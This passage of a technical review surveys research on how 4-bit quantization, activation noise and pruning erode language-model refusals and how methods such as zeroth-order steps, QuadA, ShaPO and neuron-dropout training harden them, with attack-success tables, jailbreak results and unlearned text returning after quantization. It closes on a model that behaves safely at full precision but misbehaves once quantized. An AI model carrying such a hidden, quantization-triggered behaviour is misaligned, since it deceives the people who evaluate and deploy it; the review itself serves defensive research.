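In a model with 8 billion weights, a random direction gives very little information about the slope, because its typical cosine similarity with the true slope is about 1 in 90,000. Liu and colleagues show that the largest safe step shrinks as the number of weights grows, so training a model entirely with zeroth-order steps would take far too long. They therefore run 100 ordinary steps on 800 safety examples first, and then 10 zeroth-order steps.

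They also prove that one zeroth-order step from a point where the exact slope is zero reduces the average harm from random noise, if the step is small enough and the noise-averaged loss still has a slope there. A hundred ordinary steps won't bring a real model exactly to such a point. The underlying theory in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) assumes convex losses, but the losses of language models aren't convex, and the number of steps in its guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. Neither result shows that ten steps will noticeably flatten a large model.

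The zeroth-order stage can update all the layers or only those most sensitive to disturbance. To rank the layers, the program disturbs one at a time and measures the rise in the loss on safety examples:

layer score = (rise after adding random noise) + λ · (rise after rounding the layer)

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct this picked layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. SNIP picked layers 13 to 16, and Wanda picked the last four.

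### Results at 4 bits

The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rates (ASR) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell lists three scores, from the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and a search for refusal phrases.

| Version | Full precision | W4A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7, 8.3, 13.3 | 21.0, 18.3, 22.8 | 25.7, 37.0, 41.3 |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7, 5.7, 7.3 | 9.0, 8.3, 13.7 | 14.7, 25.0, 31.7 |
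| Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7, 5.7, 7.3 | 6.7, 5.7, 8.3 | 14.0, 19.7, 33.3 |
| Plus 10, most sensitive layers | 7.0, 5.7, 7.7 | 9.0, 7.3, 10.0 | 12.3, 17.7, 27.3 |
| Plus 10, SNIP's layers | 7.0, 5.7, 7.7 | 11.3, 9.3, 12.7 | 16.7, 23.3, 31.7 |
| Plus 10, Wanda's layers | 7.0, 5.7, 7.7 | 13.7, 12.0, 16.0 | 19.3, 26.3, 37.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. W4A16 quantization raised the original model's attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, by 10.3 points and the retrained model's by only 2.3. The zeroth-order steps on all layers then removed that 2.3-point increase.

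The three scores come from three ways of judging replies to the same HarmBench requests, so they don't confirm each other independently, although Liu and colleagues describe them as three benchmarks. The rates are consistent with a set of 300 requests. If that is the number, the zeroth-order steps reduced the harmful replies at W4A16 from 27 to 20, from 25 to 17 or from 41 to 25, depending on the judge.

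Judging by the rows below, much of this could be chance. All four zeroth-order versions behaved almost identically at full precision, but after rounding to W4A16 their HarmBench scores ranged from 6.7% to 13.7%. Their average was 10.2%, slightly worse than the 9.0% without any zeroth-order steps. A tiny change to the weights alters which ones round up or down, and Kaya's matched-noise copies showed how far such differences alone can shift refusal. Repeating the experiment with ten random steps of the same size would show whether the zeroth-order direction matters.

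To rule out the effect of extra training, Liu and colleagues compared 110 ordinary steps with 100 ordinary steps plus 10 zeroth-order steps. They report a lower average ASR for the mixed run under quantization, weight noise and activation noise, but show this only in a chart. They also list four learning rates and five values of β for the zeroth-order stage without saying which prompts they used to choose among them. If they used the test prompts, the best of the 20 combinations would look good partly by luck.

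The noise tests don't match the theory well. The proof concerns random noise in the weights, but zeroth-order steps on all layers changed nothing under that noise. At noise level 2 in the paper's units, the three scores stayed at 12.0%, 10.7% and 14.7%. Updating four selected layers lowered the first two by about a point, whichever four the program updated. The cause may be something the three runs shared, such as the 16-bit format of their saved weights. When the noise was instead in the activations, at 8% of their spread, the steps on all layers lowered each score by about 1 point. For example, the HarmBench classifier's score fell from 15.3% to 14.4%.

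Qwen2-7B-Instruct is a poor test of the method because W4A16 quantization didn't weaken its refusals. Its HarmBench score went from 29.7% to 27.7%. At W4A4 its perplexity passed 3,000, and the HarmBench classifier found no harmful replies, but the phrase search counted every reply as a successful attack.

The ten steps took only 152 seconds on top of 1,147 for the ordinary training and used a third of the peak memory, because they need no backward calculation. The loss of usefulness comes from the ordinary steps. Hardening lowered Llama's average accuracy on 11 general tasks from 67.8% to 66.5% at full precision and from 65.3% to 63.0% at W4A16. Liu and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, which 100 steps of extra safety training could easily have raised.

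### Safety training with noise in the activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, add noise during safety training. They study methods that speed up a model by simplifying its activations. Some methods round the activations, some set small ones to zero, and some replace the activation function with a polynomial so that a server can compute on encrypted text. The weights stay at 16 bits.

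Rounding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations with SmoothQuant raised the share of AdvBench requests it answered from 0.19% to 41.9% at 8 bits and 55.2% at 4 bits. The 8-bit result is surprising because Al Hakim and colleagues found no loss of refusals in the same model with LLM.int8(), which also uses 8-bit activations. LLM.int8() computes outliers separately at 16 bits, which may explain part of the difference.

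The errors from these methods resemble Gaussian noise, so the team added noise of increasing strength to ten models. In each, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to a peak, then fell as the output became gibberish. Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR peaked at 56.7%, while its perplexity barely changed (7.84 to 7.91). Llama-3.1, the paper's headline example, peaked at 69.2%, but its perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. The paper nonetheless describes the effect on usefulness as almost nil. Noise in the first four to seven layers caused nearly all the damage.

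Their method, QuadA, is DPO with three changes:

1. The program adds noise at the strength that produced the peak ASR.
2. It adds the noise only in the sensitive early layers.
3. An extra term in the loss rewards the model for giving different prompts similar activations in the first layer. In the original models, harmful prompts formed a cluster there, and the noise scattered it into the region of harmless prompts.

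The noise trains the model to refuse even when its activations are slightly wrong, so a refusal with a small margin keeps producing a high loss until the margin widens. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last three columns are for retrained models under noise.

| Model | Original, no noise | Original, peak noise | DPO without noise | DPO with noise 10% stronger | QuadA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
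| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3 | 56.7 | 40.8 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 45.8 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.6 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 52.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, unlike those Liu and colleagues found. The DPO column shows that ordinary safety training on the same data isn't enough.

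The fourth results column is hard to explain. A model trained with slightly stronger noise should cope with slightly weaker noise about as well, yet its ASR on Llama-3.1 was 45.8% instead of 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the exact strength matters. If they are right, the protection may hold only over a narrow range of noise, which is a problem for a developer who can't know what error a user's software will introduce. But in their plots, QuadA models stay safe over a wide range of noise levels.

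QuadA also protected against jailbreaks at full precision. On Llama-3.1, a suffix attack succeeded 36.0% of the time against the original model, 34.9% after ordinary DPO and 0% after QuadA. An attack that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded 75.3% of the time against the original, 58.4% after DPO and 0.2% after QuadA. Because the rates after QuadA were this low for every attack, the model should also be tested for over-refusal. The paper measures usefulness by perplexity, which can't detect over-refusal because a model that refused every question would still predict Wikipedia text well.

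The training set had 73,900 examples, compared with Liu and colleagues' 800. The main tests of the defence use simulated noise instead of a real quantizer, so they don't show whether it works with 4-bit weights. Noise in the activations may be a fair stand-in for rounded weights, since both disturb the same sums, but checking this would require running the hardened models through AWQ or GPTQ.

### Refusal that rests on a few neurons

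Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, found that disturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss. Their method, ShaPO, flattens the loss for those neurons only. Instead of a random direction, it uses the direction that raises the loss fastest:

1. The program computes the gradient for the selected weights, about the top 1% by its score.
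2. It shifts those weights a fixed distance along the gradient, so that the loss gets worse.
3. It computes a new gradient at the shifted point and uses that to update the original weights.

Each such update takes two forward and backward passes instead of one, so the program does it only every few steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ShaPO beat ordinary preference training on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request and when the training data had wrong labels. Rounding or pruning the resulting models would be a natural next test.

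*Addition by Subtraction*, by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), takes the opposite approach and trains the model to stop relying on those neurons. The method first finds the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. During preference training, it switches them off in stages, starting with the most influential, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. Switching them all off at once would remove the model's refusals and some of its general ability, and training would have to rebuild both.

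Suppose refusal has a margin of 4, and three neurons supply 3 of it. Deleting them leaves a margin of 1. If 40 neurons supply 0.1 each instead, deleting any three leaves 3.7. In tests on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, attackers still had little success after deleting three times as many safety neurons as it took to break the original model. Removing the refusal direction was also much less effective, and the models largely kept their general ability.

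Those experiments concern deliberate attacks. Wanda and magnitude pruning don't target safety neurons, but at 50% sparsity they remove far more weights than the attacks do, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other. Some methods train models specifically for pruning. *SAFE* (2025), which looks for minima that are both flat and sparse, reports better general performance after pruning, but that isn't evidence about refusal. Of the hardening methods here, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's seems the most likely to work for pruned models, and it could be tested with one run of Wanda and a few hundred harmful requests.

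Flatness also helps less as changes to the weights get larger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a flatness-seeking optimizer limited the early loss of refusals while a model trained on a small amount of harmless data, but the attack success rate was high again with more data.

### Unlearned text that comes back at 4 bits

Unlearning is training meant to remove something a model has learned, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining the model from scratch. Like the last stages of safety training, it makes small changes to a finished model, and rounding may erase them.

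In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a constraint to preserve general ability kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Little of the knowledge returned after 8-bit quantization. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than plain rounding at preventing its return. With one method, the score for reciting the novels was 13.0 at full precision and 75.6 at 4 bits, compared with 85.3 for the 4-bit copy of a model that had never unlearned them.

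On the 4-bit grid from the first section, a weight that unlearning lowers from 0.12 to 0.11 still rounds to 0.114, so the change disappears. At 8 bits the same change spans three grid steps and survives. But even at 4 bits, some weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary for a small change to push them over it. A change of a fifth of a step moves roughly one weight in five by a whole step, so part of the effect remains, with a lot of noise added. That may be why refusal training holds up better than unlearning. Liu and colleagues' 100 ordinary steps cut the W4A16 model's ASR from 21.0% to 9.0%, so much of their effect survived rounding.

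SURE, the remedy in the unlearning study, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the model. It measures the gradient of the forgetting loss for each module (an attention head, for example) and updates only the top 1% to 10%, at a learning rate of 0.00005 to 0.0002, where unlearning normally uses 0.00001 or less. The table shows scores on the novels; lower is better for recitation, and higher is better for the other two measures.

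| Unlearning method | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4-bit | Knowledge to keep, 4-bit | Factual accuracy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 17.9 | 51.9 | 6.0 |
| Gradient ascent with SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Preference-based | 3.2 | 66.0 | 53.2 | 6.7 |
| Preference-based with SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 6.3 |

(Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Both methods also train on related text that the model should keep.)

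SURE stopped the recitation from returning, but the quantized models scored 6 to 10 points lower on knowledge they should have kept, and one model's factual accuracy score fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

Later methods try to get the same durability with fewer drawbacks. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) restricts training to a LoRA correction, which concentrates the change so that more of it crosses the grid boundaries. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, use the curvature of the loss to find fragile weights and update only the layers most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Choosing layers doesn't fully solve the problem, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still found more leftover memorization at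 4 bits than at 8.

This literature also gives some independent support to the idea behind *Aligned but Fragile*. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compared optimizers for unlearning and found that simpler ones, including zeroth-order methods, tended to produce unlearning that survived quantization better. The most sophisticated one, which uses curvature to speed up training, did worst. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that training for flatness typically improves robustness too, but that the damage from quantization depends on the task. Removing particular texts was much less stable than removing hazardous knowledge, so results from unlearning novels may not predict what happens to refusals.

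Hardening can help only when the developer wants the model to stay safe. A malicious developer could release a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.
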